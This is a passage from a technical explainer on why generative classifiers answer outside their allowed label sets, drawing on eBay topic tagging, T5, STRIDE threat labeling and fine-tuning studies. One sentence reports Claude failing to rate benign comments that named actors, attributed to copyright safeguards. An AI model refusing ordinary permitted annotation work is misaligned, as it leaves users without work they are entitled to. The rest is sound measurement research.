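# Why text-to-text models answer outside their allowed labels, and how to keep them inside

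## Classification as text generation

A text-to-text model is a language model that takes text in and writes text out, whatever the task. This format suits translation better than classification, which means sorting an input into one of a fixed set of categories. To classify an input, the model has to write out the name of a category, and nothing in its construction limits it to the allowed names. A task's *label set* is the finite list of answers it allows, each written as a string of text. An *off-label output* is an answer that matches no string in the label set.

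In a recent case from eBay, Kasliwal and Singh (2026), in *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation*, trained three language models, with 1, 4 and 8 billion parameters, to tag messages between buyers and sellers with topics from a list of 112. For example, a buyer's message asking "Can I pick it up locally?" should get the tag "Pickup-Availability". On 39,172 test examples, the largest model produced a tag from outside the list 100 times, most often "Shipping-issue" and "shipping-label". Both are plausible tags, so they look fine in a log file, but downstream software has no rule for them.

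eBay runs the 8-billion-parameter model on roughly 250 conversational requests a second. If that load and the 0.26% error rate held all day, about 55,000 messages would get a stray tag before any clean-up.

### K outputs or a whole vocabulary

Kasliwal and Singh also trained a model that could not have made this mistake. DeBERTa-V3 belongs to the family of BERT, the Google model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *BERT*, adapted to new tasks by adding a single output layer. A BERT-style classifier reads the input and condenses it into a vector $h$. The added layer then turns $h$ into one probability per class, in a formula that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives as

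$$p(y \mid x) = \operatorname{softmax}(W h + b).$$

The matrix $W$ has one row for each class, so a task with $K$ classes gets $K$ numbers, and the prediction is the position of the largest. A lookup table outside the model matches positions to class names, for example position 2 to "neutral", so the model never handles the names. The DeBERTa tagger at eBay differs in that a message can have several topics, so each of the 112 outputs gets a separate yes-or-no probability. Even if the tagger is wrong about all 112 topics, it cannot produce a topic outside that set.

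T5, which Google released in October 2019, gave this up on purpose. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, wanted one model, one training objective and one way of producing answers for translation, summarisation, question answering and classification alike. A short prefix in the input names the task, and the model writes the answer. One of their classification tasks, MNLI, asks whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, and its label set is "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral". For the premise "I hate pigeons" and a hypothesis about feelings of animosity towards pigeons, the model trains to write the word "entailment". (Even similarity scores become strings, such as "2.6".)

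Switching to text generation adds little computation. According to *mT5* (2020), the paper on T5's multilingual successor, a text-to-text model usually generates two units of text for a classification task, the label and an end marker, while a BERT-style classifier processes one extra unit. A generative model also needs no new output layer when a topic is added, and on eBay's conversations the 8-billion-parameter one reached a macro-F1 of 0.54, against DeBERTa's 0.41. (Macro-F1 is the average across topics of a score from 0 to 1 that rewards both finding a topic and not over-assigning it.) This difference can't be credited to the design alone, since the generative model is about forty times larger. The smallest generative model, with 1 billion parameters, scored higher than DeBERTa on conversations but lower on product reviews.

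Raffel and colleagues recognized that a text-to-text model could output text that isn't an allowed label, such as "hamburger" when the only possible labels are "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction". They counted any such output as wrong and reported that they never observed one in any of their trained models.

There is no reason to doubt them, but the conditions were very favorable. T5 had trained at length on the tasks it was tested on, and most of those tasks had a handful of labels that never changed. A later T5 model, fine-tuned on question answering, did sometimes answer outside the listed options. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) mention in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that it wrote one of the options 99.4% of the time on OpenbookQA, and so something else the other 0.6%. OpenbookQA is a set of school science questions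 where the options differ from one question to the next.

An answer is *valid* if it is in the label set and *correct* if it is the right label. The scoring rule marks every invalid answer as incorrect, so accuracy does not distinguish invalid answers from valid but incorrect ones. If the right answer is "entailment", then "hamburger" and "neutral" lower the score equally.

### From scores to words

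Why "hamburger" is possible at all comes down to how these models produce text. A model reads and writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. T5's vocabulary has 32,000 of them and that of the eBay models about 130,000. At each step the model computes a score $s(v)$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary $V$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

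$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(s(v)/\tau)}{\sum_{u \in V} \exp(s(u)/\tau)}$$

The number $\tau$ is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens and a high one spreads it out.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, illustrate this with a toy vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, which score 3, 2 and 0. At $\tau = 1$ the formula gives them probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Suppose that further training pushes the score of c down from 0 to −10. Its probability falls to less than two in a million, which is tiny but still not zero, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive. Peters and Martins (2021), in *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space*, draw the general consequence: under softmax, every possible sequence of tokens has a nonzero probability. (A computer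 may round a small enough number to zero, but that is an accident of arithmetic and has nothing to do with the task.)

A BERT-style classifier that picks one class also uses softmax and gives every option some probability, but its softmax sum covers only $K$ classes, all of them valid answers. T5 sums over 32,000 tokens, almost none of which belong in an answer to an entailment question.

*Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Peters, Niculae and Martins, 2019) replaces softmax with entmax, a family of functions that can give a token a probability of exactly zero. Top-K sampling, a common method, also produces zeros by discarding all but the K highest-scoring tokens at each step. Neither helps much here, because the zeros go to low-scoring tokens and the problem with "shipping-issue" is that it scores well.

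Most labels take more than one token, so the model writes a token, adds it to what it has written so far, and computes a fresh set of scores for the next. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to an input $x$ is the product of the probabilities along the way:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

There are two basic ways to pick each token. *Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at every step, and Raffel and colleagues used it to test T5. *Sampling* draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.26 comes up about a quarter of the time.

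An invented example shows how the two can differ. The allowed labels are "refund-status", "shipping-cost" and "shipping-delay". For some message, the model gives the first token "shipping" a probability of 0.60 and "refund" 0.40 (ignoring the small probability of other tokens). After "shipping", it gives "-issue" 0.40, "-cost" 0.35 and "-delay" 0.25. After "refund", it gives "-status" 0.95.

| Answer | Probability | In the label set? |
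|---|---|---|
| refund-status | 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38 | yes |
| shipping-issue | 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 | no |
| shipping-cost | 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.21 | yes |
| shipping-delay | 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15 | yes |
| anything else | 0.02 | no |

Greedy decoding picks "shipping" and then "-issue", so it produces a label outside the list every time it processes this message. The most probable complete answer, "refund-status", is on the list, but greedy decoding fixes the first token before evaluating what can follow. Sampling produces an answer outside the list 26% of the time. If the probabilities of "-issue" and "-cost" are swapped, a shift of five points, greedy decoding produces the valid "shipping-cost" every time, while sampling still produces an invalid answer in 23% of draws.

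So a greedy model fails only if an off-label token has the highest probability at some step; a positive probability is not enough. But softmax assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and nothing in the procedure prevents an off-label token from ranking first on an untested input.

### Label mass

The yes rows in the table add up to 0.74. This sum is the *label mass*, the total probability that a model gives to the strings in the label set. For a label set $L$ and an input $x$,

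$$\text{label mass}(L, x) = \sum_{\ell \in L} P(\ell \mid x).$$

Wiegreffe and colleagues introduced the measure as "probability mass on answer choices". In their illustration, a question asks what a person who wants to submerge themselves in water should use, and the choices are "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A model that gives these probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35 has a label mass of 0.9. The remaining 0.1 can go to sensible strings that are not on the list, such as "bathtub". Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) had already described this effect in *Surface Form Competition*. Different wordings of one idea, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for a fixed amount of probability, so any probability that goes to an unlisted wording reduces the listed one's share.

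The formula counts some answers twice when one label is the beginning of another. For example, if "2" and "200" are both labels and the model splits numbers into digits, the product for "2" covers every answer that starts with "2", so the sum counts "200" twice. Wiegreffe and colleagues prove that label mass stays at or below 1 as long as no label is a prefix of another. This is because labels with a shared beginning must differ at some later token, and the probabilities of the different tokens at that point cannot add up to more than 1. Multiplying in the probability of the end marker also solves the problem, since the product for "2" then covers only the answer that stops after "2".

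Under sampling at temperature 1 with the end marker included, label mass is the probability that the answer is valid. Under greedy decoding, label mass is less directly related to validity. In the example, greedy decoding is certain to fail with a label mass of 0.74 and certain to succeed with one of 0.77. Label mass doesn't measure correctness under either method, since a model that always answers "neutral" with full confidence has a label mass of practically 1.

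### Less likely or impossible

Developers can raise the label mass through fine-tuning, prompting or in-context examples. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the task with their right answers, which changes the model's weights. The other two methods change the input and leave the weights as they were. Prompting adds an instruction, such as "answer only yes or no", while in-context examples are solved cases placed before the real question. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, typically used between 10 and 100 of these examples.

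Fine-tuning changes the function that computes the scores, and a prompt changes the input to that function. The scores still go through the same softmax over the same vocabulary, so training and prompting can bring the total probability of the allowed labels very close to 1 and make off-label answers extremely rare, but they can't reduce the probability of an off-label answer to zero. *mT5* makes the same point about the related task of copying an answer from a passage. Its developers hope that the model learns to stay within the passage, but this is "not a hard constraint".

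An answer is impossible only if the model has no output for it, as with DeBERTa, or if something rules it out after the model computes its scores. The framework of Ji and colleagues does the latter by restricting which tokens can receive any probability. Every token outside the permitted set gets exactly zero, whatever its score, and the probabilities of the permitted tokens sum to one. Constrained decoding applies this restriction each time the model generates a token, blocking any token that cannot lead to an allowed answer.

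The difference matters even when a model produces no stray tags in testing. If eBay's largest model had produced none in its 39,172 test examples, the usual 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate would still have been about one in 13,000, and it would have applied only to messages that resemble the test set.

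## How often models leave the label set, and what they say instead

Measured failure rates run from zero to 100%, so an average would mean little. They differ mainly between models fine-tuned on the task and models that are only prompted. Papers also define failure differently, with some counting only labels from outside the list and others counting every answer from which their software failed to extract a label.

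### Models fine-tuned on the task

All three of eBay's generative models invented tags, and the largest did so most often. Kasliwal and Singh give these counts for the 39,172 test items:

| Model | Items with an invented tag | Share | Distinct invented tags | Most frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 42 | 0.11% | 22 | shipping-issue, shipping-insurance |
| 4B | 54 | 0.14% | 17 | shipping-complaint, shipping-issue |
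| 8B | 100 | 0.26% | 29 | shipping-issue, shipping-label |

The difference between 42 and 54 could easily be chance, but the rise to 100 is too large for that. With only one model of each size, though, the rise may reflect how that training run went rather than the model's size. The 8-billion-parameter model is also the most accurate of the three, so choosing by accuracy here means choosing the model with the most stray tags.

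The DeBERTa classifier, which cannot invent tags, takes 58 milliseconds, compared with 241 for the largest generative model. On this data, the guarantee against invented tags lowered accuracy only when the list of topics was long. On ten randomly chosen topics, DeBERTa reached a macro-F1 of 0.54, ahead of the generative model's 0.47. On all 112 topics, including the rarest, DeBERTa fell to 0.35 while the generative model stayed at 0.47.

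Fine-tuning a generative model can also reduce the number of unusable answers to zero. In *Data Quality Enhancement on the Basis of Diversity with Large Language Models*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on six data sets of reviews and news with two to five labels each. They found no unusable answers on 38,073 test items. The obvious difference from eBay is the number of labels, although eBay's models also write several tags for some messages, which gives those messages more chances to fail.

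### Models with only a prompt

Before fine-tuning, the same Qwen2 model failed often, and the pattern is odd:

| Data set | Labels | Test items | Unusable answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR (customer reviews) | 2 | 376 | 56 | 14.9% |
| MR (film reviews) | 2 | 1,066 | 156 | 14.6% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2 | 1,821 | 227 | 12.5% |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 2 | 25,000 | 1,094 | 4.4% |
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 7,600 | 167 | 2.2% |
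| SST-5 (film reviews) | 5 | 2,210 | 2 | 0.1% |

SST-2 and SST-5 come from the same collection of film reviews. SST-2 allows only "positive" and "negative", while SST-5 adds "very positive", "very negative" and "neutral". Zeng and colleagues suggest that two categories do not divide these reviews well. If the model answers "neutral" for a lukewarm review, that answer is valid on SST-5 but not on SST-2.

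A study from the year before found that models answered outside the label set more often when the list was longer. Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy (2023), in *Wisdom of Instruction-Tuned Language Model Crowds. Exploring Model Label Variation*, tested descendants of T5 trained on many tasks phrased as instructions. The two Flan models answered outside the label set about 1% of the time, and T0 and Tk-Instruct about 2%. By task, the rate was below 1% with two or three labels but 13% when the models had to pick one of five review topics. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the number of topics and their wordy names, such as "fashion accessories". Across the two studies, then, the number of labels alone does not predict the failure rate. In both, failures may rise when the list lacks the words the model would have chosen on its own.

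An experiment on label wording fits this reading. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) tested twenty pairs of label words on sentiment and safety classification, including pairs with no natural link to either task, such as "right" and "left". The prompts contained solved examples but no instruction or list of labels. Three of the five main models were diffusion language models, which start from masked positions and fill them in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right.

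iLLaDA, a diffusion model, matched neither "right" nor "left" on 37 to 80% of the 200 queries in each setting, depending on the number of examples in the prompt. When it did use one of the two words, it was correct 90 to 100% of the time, so it could do the task but still answered outside the label set. Diffusion can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-9B, which generates text one token at a time, answered outside the same pair on 45 to 74% of queries when the prompt had few examples. With more examples, it mostly used the two allowed words.

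The 100% figure comes from the same paper, where two versions of a diffusion model called Dream never produced an allowed label on a four-label news task, even with twelve or more examples. Such a consistent failure looks more like a formatting problem than a series of separate mistakes about the news.

Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, did put the list in the prompt. They asked eight models from the Llama family to sort threats to 5G networks into STRIDE, a standard scheme with six categories: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A threat could belong to several categories, and the prompt told the models to name the applicable ones and add nothing else. Four of the models had extra training on telecommunications or security text. Adding up the results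 by model size gives:

| Model size | Invalid, greedy decoding | Invalid, sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 10 of 36 (28%) | 116 of 360 (32%) |
| 3B | 5 of 36 (14%) | 52 of 360 (14%) |
| 8B | 1 of 84 (1%) | 32 of 840 (4%) |

The trend with size is clear, but the rates for single configurations (0 to 67% with greedy decoding, 0 to 70% with sampling) should be read with caution. The study used only six threats, so under greedy decoding one bad answer moves a configuration's rate by 17 points. At 8B, 25 of the 32 sampled failures came from one configuration, a Cisco security model prompted with examples but without its chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the model's reply. With the template, the same model had no failures in 60 answers. Adding the template does not always help, though. For the general-purpose 1B model with examples, it raised the sampled failure rate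 from 17% to 70%.

### Recent large models

Many recent large models have no failures on simple formats. *CueClash* (2026), which tests whether models that read images can judge three-dimensional relations, reports no unparseable answers in 1,800 for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and six other models at their standard settings. The exception is Grok 4.7, with 2.2% of its answers unparseable. The same share of its answers reached the token limit.

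*Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) compares models that label social media posts for anxiety and related conditions. GPT-5.6 Luna returned no usable label on 15.1% of posts, while Claude Sonnet 5 always returned a valid one with the same prompt. Removing some of the text from the posts barely changed GPT-5.6 Luna's rate (14.9%), which the authors take as a sign of a general weakness in following instructions.

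*Beyond Consensus* (2025) used 14 models to judge the output of other models. About 18,000 of 193,000 outputs ended up without a label because the judging model's answer failed, a rate between these extremes. The larger judges, such as Claude Opus 3 and GPT-4.1, had fewer missing labels than GPT-4o mini.

### What the models write

Many stray answers contain a sound judgement in the wrong words. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rate the offensiveness and politeness of online comments on five-point scales. In 14 of its 22 failures, the model gave the label in Polish because the comment was in Polish. In the STRIDE study, where the prompt numbered the six categories, one model replied "2, 3, 4, 5, 6". Qwen3.5's "wrong" is similarly close to "left", since both words are opposites of "right", though in different senses.

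New labels built from parts of old ones, such as eBay's "shipping-issue" and "return-issue", are harder to deal with because a message tagged "shipping-issue" might belong under any of several listed shipping topics, or under none.

Other answers name a middle option that the label list lacks. The chat-tuned diffusion model LLaDA-Instruct often wrote "neutral" when the examples used only two labels. With three to eight examples in the prompt, "neutral" made up 91 to 97% of its answers outside the two labels, but it disappeared with 24 examples. Qwen3.5 likewise answered "middle" when the labels were "right" and "left".

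A reply can also give more than one answer. Pourhanifeh and colleagues found models that gave one set of STRIDE categories and then a different set for the same threat. Naming two categories was allowed, but it was unclear which set was the answer. The researchers also rejected replies whose explanation contradicted the label, and one reply that redefined the scheme by stating that "Spoofing is a Denial of Service threat."

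Some models give an explanation but no classification. When asked about an attack that links two identifiers, the GUTI (a temporary code for a subscriber) and the IMEI (a handset's serial number), one model answered that "GUTI is a threat, while IMEI is a vulnerability". Both are identifiers, and neither "threat" nor "vulnerability" is a STRIDE category. Other replies in the study were blank, consisted only of symbols or broke off partway. None of the replies stated that the model was unable to decide.

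Some answers are cut off because the experimenter limited their length. In *Linguistic Intelligence in Large Language Models for Telecommunications*, Ahmed, Piovesan and colleagues (2024) asked for one of three labels ("Non-Security", "Security" or "Undefined") and stopped each model after three tokens. Falcon and Mistral sometimes produced "Understood. I will" or "Based on the". The limit saved computation, but it also caused failures on answers that could have gone on to name a valid label.

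The remaining eight GPT-4o failures in Schäfer and colleagues' study were requests for more input. The comments were very short or were themselves questions, and the model treated them as an incomplete task. Claude failed three times, always on a comment that named famous actors. The researchers attribute these failures to Claude's copyright safeguards.

### How the count depends on the parser

Most of these studies rely on a parser, a script that extracts a label from the model's text. A strict parser can produce most of the failures by itself. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell universal social norms from culturally specific ones, at first recorded 390 of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers on one task as unknown. A second parsing pass over the same stored text cut this to 56. On another task, the second pass only cut the count from 598 to 486. Claude Opus 4.7 had between 10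 and 37 unknown answers per task, and neither re-parsing nor asking the model again recovered any of them.

Guo and Yuan traced a similar error to how words are split into tokens. A parser that checks only the first token cannot recognize "ancient" if the model writes it as "an" plus "cient". In one run LLaDA wrote "ancient" for all 200 queries, and such a parser recorded none of them. For the pair "moral" and "immoral", the apparent failure rate dropped from about 100% to zero once they read whole words. When two readings disagreed in their main experiments, they kept the one with fewer invalid answers, so their remaining failure rates are more likely too low than too high.

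Parsers can also count a valid answer as incorrect. In *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026), Claude 4.5 discussed every lettered option before settling on one, and the script marked it wrong even when its final choice was right. This kind of error isn't visible in the accuracy figure, and the authors noticed it only because the model did worse than they expected. A looser parser has the opposite problem, since a keyword search for "universal" would also match "this norm is not universal".

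### What happens to failures in the score

After parsing, someone has to decide what an unusable answer is worth. The untuned Qwen2 model's results on customer reviews show how much this matters. Its published accuracy of 80.9% fits a count of 304 correct answers out of 376, with the 56 unusable ones marked as wrong. The same answers could have produced very different scores:

| Treatment of the 56 unusable answers | Correct | Accuracy |
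|---|---|---|
| Mark them as wrong | 304 of 376 | 80.9% |
| Substitute a default label that is right half the time | 332 of 376 | 88.3% |
| Leave them out | 304 of 320 | 95.0% |

Fine-tuning on the full data set raised the published accuracy to 94.95%, almost the same as the untuned model's accuracy on its usable answers. Most of the apparent gain in judging sentiment may therefore come from answering in the right form, though the 56 reviews could also have been harder than the rest. Format explains very little of the gain on AG News, where leaving out the unusable answers raises the untuned model's accuracy only from 69.6% to 71.2%, compared with 95.4% after fine-tuning.

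Counting unparseable answers as wrong at least keeps them in the score, but it mixes them with real misjudgements. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest macro-F1 in the anxiety study, 0.667, although it scored 0.806 on the anxiety class. The authors recommend reporting the share of parseable answers alongside accuracy, which would let readers distinguish unparseable answers from misjudgements.

Excluding invalid answers from a score can make a bad model look like the best one. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models how much responsibility or blame a person deserves, and excluded invalid answers from accuracy. This does little harm when failures are rare, but it matters a lot in the STRIDE study, where the highest F1 under greedy decoding, 75%, belongs to a 1B telecommunications model that gave usable answers for only two of the six threats.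 Pourhanifeh and colleagues therefore multiply F1 by the share of valid answers, which lowers that model's score to 25%.

A default label hides the failures most thoroughly, because afterwards every item has a valid answer. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues replaced each invalid answer with the most common class for the task. On topic detection, that means 13% of the labels came from a rule and not from a model, and some of them were correct by luck. *SynthAVE* (2026), a system that uses language models to check product data, turns unparseable verdicts into "UNKNOWN". This is a cautious choice, but "UNKNOWN" is also a verdict that a model can reach on purpose, so the final labels no longer separate doubt from a formatting error. (The system does log the original text.)

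Schäfer and colleagues recorded failures as "not offensive" or "not polite" so that every comment kept the same number of ratings. With 25 failures among thousands of comments, the effect on their results is negligible. For the Polish comments, though, the rule discarded ratings that GPT-4o had given. If it had answered in Polish that a comment was extremely offensive, the comment would have been recorded as "not offensive".

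## What fine-tuning teaches a model about its labels

Fine-tuning shows a model thousands of inputs with their correct labels. If all of those labels are on the allowed list, the model mostly learns the list. It does so only as a by-product, because training compares the model's output with the correct label one token at a time and never uses the list itself.

eBay's training labels may not all have been on the list either. Kasliwal and Singh had GPT-4o write them, using a prompt that defined the topics and told it to choose among them. Experts audited the results and the team revised the prompt over several rounds, but any invented tag they missed became a correct answer for the smaller models to imitate. Some of the "shipping-issue" tags may have started that way. Even if every training label had been on the list, the smaller models could still have answered outside it.

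### What the loss rewards

Fine-tuning usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss. For an input $x$ whose right answer $y$ has $T$ tokens, this is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each term is large when the model gives the right next token a low probability, and it approaches zero as that probability approaches 1. The derivative shows what this does to the scores. At a step where the right token is $y_t$, the derivative with respect to the score of a token $v$ (at temperature 1) is

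$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s(v)} = \begin{cases} p(v) - 1 & \text{if } v = y_t \\ p(v) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its derivative, raising the right token's score and lowering each wrong token's score in proportion to that token's current probability. A wrong token with probability 0.2 is pushed down 2,000 times harder than one with probability 0.0001. Because the push weakens as the probability falls, the probability keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

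The training loss does not distinguish valid labels from invalid ones. If the right answer is "entailment", and "neutral" and "hamburger" each have a probability of 0.01, training pushes both down equally. The model still ends up avoiding "hamburger" more because it learns the label set from how often each answer is correct in the training examples, and "neutral" is sometimes correct while "hamburger" never is.

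Some training recipes deliberately leave wrong tokens a little probability. In *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) used label smoothing of 0.1, which they describe as a default for T5 models. Label smoothing lowers the target for the right token from 1 to about 0.9 and spreads the rest over the whole vocabulary. Under sampling, a model that matched this target exactly would pick some other token about 10% of the time. Wang and colleagues instead used beam search, which keeps the most probable partial answers at each step (four in their case). Smoothing is mostly harmless with beam search, because no single wrong token gets enough probability to outrank the right one.

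Even without smoothing, the small probabilities left on wrong tokens add up over a label. If a well-trained model gives each token of a three-token label a probability of 0.999, the whole label has a probability of $0.999^3 \approx 0.997$, so about 0.3% of sampled answers differ from the intended label. Some of those will be a different valid label, and the rest will fall outside the set. If a message needs four such labels, the answer has twelve tokens, and about 1.2% of sampled answers will contain an error. Greedy decoding makes no errors here, because it goes wrong only when a wrong token ranks first.

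A low average loss does not rule out such inputs. If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.999 on each of 1,000 messages, its average loss is 0.001. Another model could give the right token a probability of practically 1 on 999 messages and only 0.37 on the last, and have the same average loss. Greedy decoding makes no mistakes with the first model, but with the second it gets the last message wrong if another token has a probability above 0.37.

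*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that the training objectives of language models would lead them to make false statements even if the training data contained no errors.

### Labels in pieces

Because the loss is a sum over tokens, the model learns its labels token by token. In an example from Kasliwal and Singh, a buyer asks about local pickup and the seller replies "Yes, pickup is available! Where are you located?" The reply gets two tags, "Pickup-Availability-Confirmation" and "Pickup-Location". If the tokenizer splits these tags at the hyphens, the model learns that "-Availability" and "-Location" can both follow "Pickup", and that "-Confirmation" can follow "-Availability".

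Suppose a buyer confirms an address. "Pickup-Location-Confirmation" would be a sensible tag, whether or not it is on the list. Training lowered the score of "-Confirmation" wherever the correct label ended at "-Location", but the same weights compute the scores in both contexts, so some of what the model learned about adding "-Confirmation" after "-Availability" can carry over. "Shipping-issue" seems to have arisen the same way.

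Sometimes a model is meant to build new labels. *Open Vocabulary Extreme Classification Using Generative Models* (2022) tested a fine-tuned model on data sets in which some test labels never appear in training, and the model wrote some of those labels correctly. Kasliwal and Singh argue that their generative model does well on rare topics because it can use the meaning of a topic's name, but the evidence for this is modest. Their model leads DeBERTa by 12 points of macro-F1 on all topics and by 10 points on topics with at least 1,000 training examples, so rare topics account for little of the lead.

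The model also has to learn where a label ends, since "Pickup-Availability" is also the beginning of a longer tag. It learns this only if the training answers contain an end marker. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Fine tune model auto complete label category*, a user had fine-tuned two GPT-3 models on categories that included "Wages". One model returned "Wages & Overtime" followed by a company name and more text, even at temperature 0. The user fixed this by ending every training answer with two line breaks.

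Developers can also remove the end marker from training by accident. Training code often pads short examples to a common length and ignores the padding when it computes the loss. If the padding token is the same as the end marker, the code ignores the real end markers too, and the model doesn't learn to stop. If it then keeps writing after the right label, a strict comparison with the label list rejects the answer.

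### Format before content

Fine-tuning can also teach a model its labels so well that it uses them for tasks where they make no sense. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of mT5 on Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), which has 2,490 training examples. The model reads two sentences and writes "True" if the first implies the second and "False" if it does not. At various points in training, the researchers tested it on other tasks, with one solved example in each prompt to show the kind of answer they wanted.

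After 300 training steps, 90% of the model's answers to trivia questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it also answered "True" or "False" to more than 99% of requests to translate English into German. With 64 examples per step, 300 steps are fewer than eight passes through the data.

Wang and colleagues call it *format specialization* when a fine-tuned model answers in its training format even though the prompt asks for something else. They use "format" to mean whatever the training answers have in common, such as length, language and style. In RTE, every training answer is one of two words.

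The table compares the original model with the same model after standard fine-tuning on RTE and after a two-stage method that Wang and colleagues developed as a remedy.

| Test task | Answer wanted | Original model | Standard fine-tuning | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | True, False | 47.7 | 92.1 | 92.8 |
| CB (entailment) | True, False, Neither | 46.4 | 73.2 | 66.1 |
| TriviaQA | a short fact | 17.6 | 0.15 | 17.6 |
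| XSum | a one-sentence summary | 6.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 |

The first two rows show accuracy, the TriviaQA row shows the percentage of exact matches, and the XSum row shows a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. The CB score improved under standard fine-tuning because CB is similar to the fine-tuning task and has nearly the same labels. When given a news article about Lewis Hamilton winning the Italian Grand Prix, the original model wrote that he had won the British Grand Prix, and the fine-tuned model summarized the article as "True".

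To find out when the model learns the format, Wang and colleagues made a copy of RTE with randomly shuffled labels. Every answer in the copy is still "True" or "False", but it no longer depends on the sentences, so the model can learn only the format. They computed the gradient, the direction in which training would move the weights, on the same inputs with the real labels and with the shuffled ones. Before the first training step, the cosine similarity of the two gradients was about 1, meaning that they pointed in almost the same direction. After 400 steps it was around 0.2. Most of the drop came after step 300, when the model was already answering trivia questions with "True" or "False".

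The derivative of the loss suggests why. Suppose the untrained model gives "True" and "False" a probability of 0.01 each. When the label is "True", the score for "True" gets an upward push of 0.99 and the score for "False" gets a downward push of 0.01, and the reverse happens when the label is "False". If half the examples have each label, both words get an average upward push of 0.49, no matter which sentences go with which label. Real and shuffled labels therefore give nearly the same gradient.

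Once both words have a probability of about 0.5, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average, and the remaining gradient depends on the content of the sentences. The early push hardly depends on the input, which would explain why it also raised the scores of "True" and "False" on trivia questions.

The two-stage method is meant to store the format outside the model. The first stage freezes the model's weights and trains only a soft prompt, a sequence of 100 vectors placed before the input. The second stage keeps the soft prompt in place but frozen, and trains the model. Since the soft prompt already produces the right format, training has less need to teach it to the model. The user keeps the soft prompt for RTE and removes it for other tasks.

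The order of the stages is essential. When Wang and colleagues trained the soft prompt and the model together, the TriviaQA score was 0.75. The score was 0.83 with a fixed random soft prompt, and 0.03 when a solved example in ordinary words replaced the soft prompt.

With this method, translation recovered only partly after training on RTE. An 8-billion-parameter PaLM model trained on English-French translation still lost some of its skill on other tasks, though less than with standard fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues also point out that there is no guarantee of how much of the format the soft prompt will absorb. Although the method protects other tasks, the model can still answer outside the allowed labels on RTE.

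### Clinging to the old labels

A model with this habit can answer a new task with the labels from its old one. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned mT5 on OpenbookQA, where the answers are the letters A to D, and then tested it on CB and on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its accuracy was 0.00 on both, while the original model had scored 46% on CB and 50% on WiC. Random guessing between "True" and "False" would have got about half of WiC right, so the fine-tuned model must have stopped writing those words almost entirely, and it was presumably writing letters instead. After two-stage training on OpenbookQA, the scores were 41% on CB and 50% on WiC.

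This matters for any classifier whose labels change. A generative model can take on new topics without a new output layer, but fine-tuning on the old list strongly biases it toward the old names. If eBay renamed a topic in the prompt without retraining the model, the model might well keep writing the old name.

Two later studies found the same behavior in other models. In *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on 2,000 examples of a classification task. When they then asked the models to write summaries or questions, the models mostly wrote class labels and scored close to zero.

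Part of the problem was that the prompts all began with the same "###" marker. With more distinct prompts, a model trained on the sentiment of Amazon reviews began to write summaries, but it still could not write questions. Adding solved examples to the training inputs also reduced the problem but lowered accuracy on the classification tasks.

*Amuro & Char* (Sun and Dredze, 2024) measured how much fine-tuning on one kind of task harmed performance on another, using versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, from many stages of pre-training. Fine-tuning on classification cut scores on text-writing tasks by 61.4% on average. Fine-tuning on text-writing tasks left classification scores unchanged, but this is weak evidence that the model would keep to its allowed labels. The evaluation took the highest-scoring label as the prediction, so an off-label answer could not occur, and the model was only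 guessing on these tasks before fine-tuning.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

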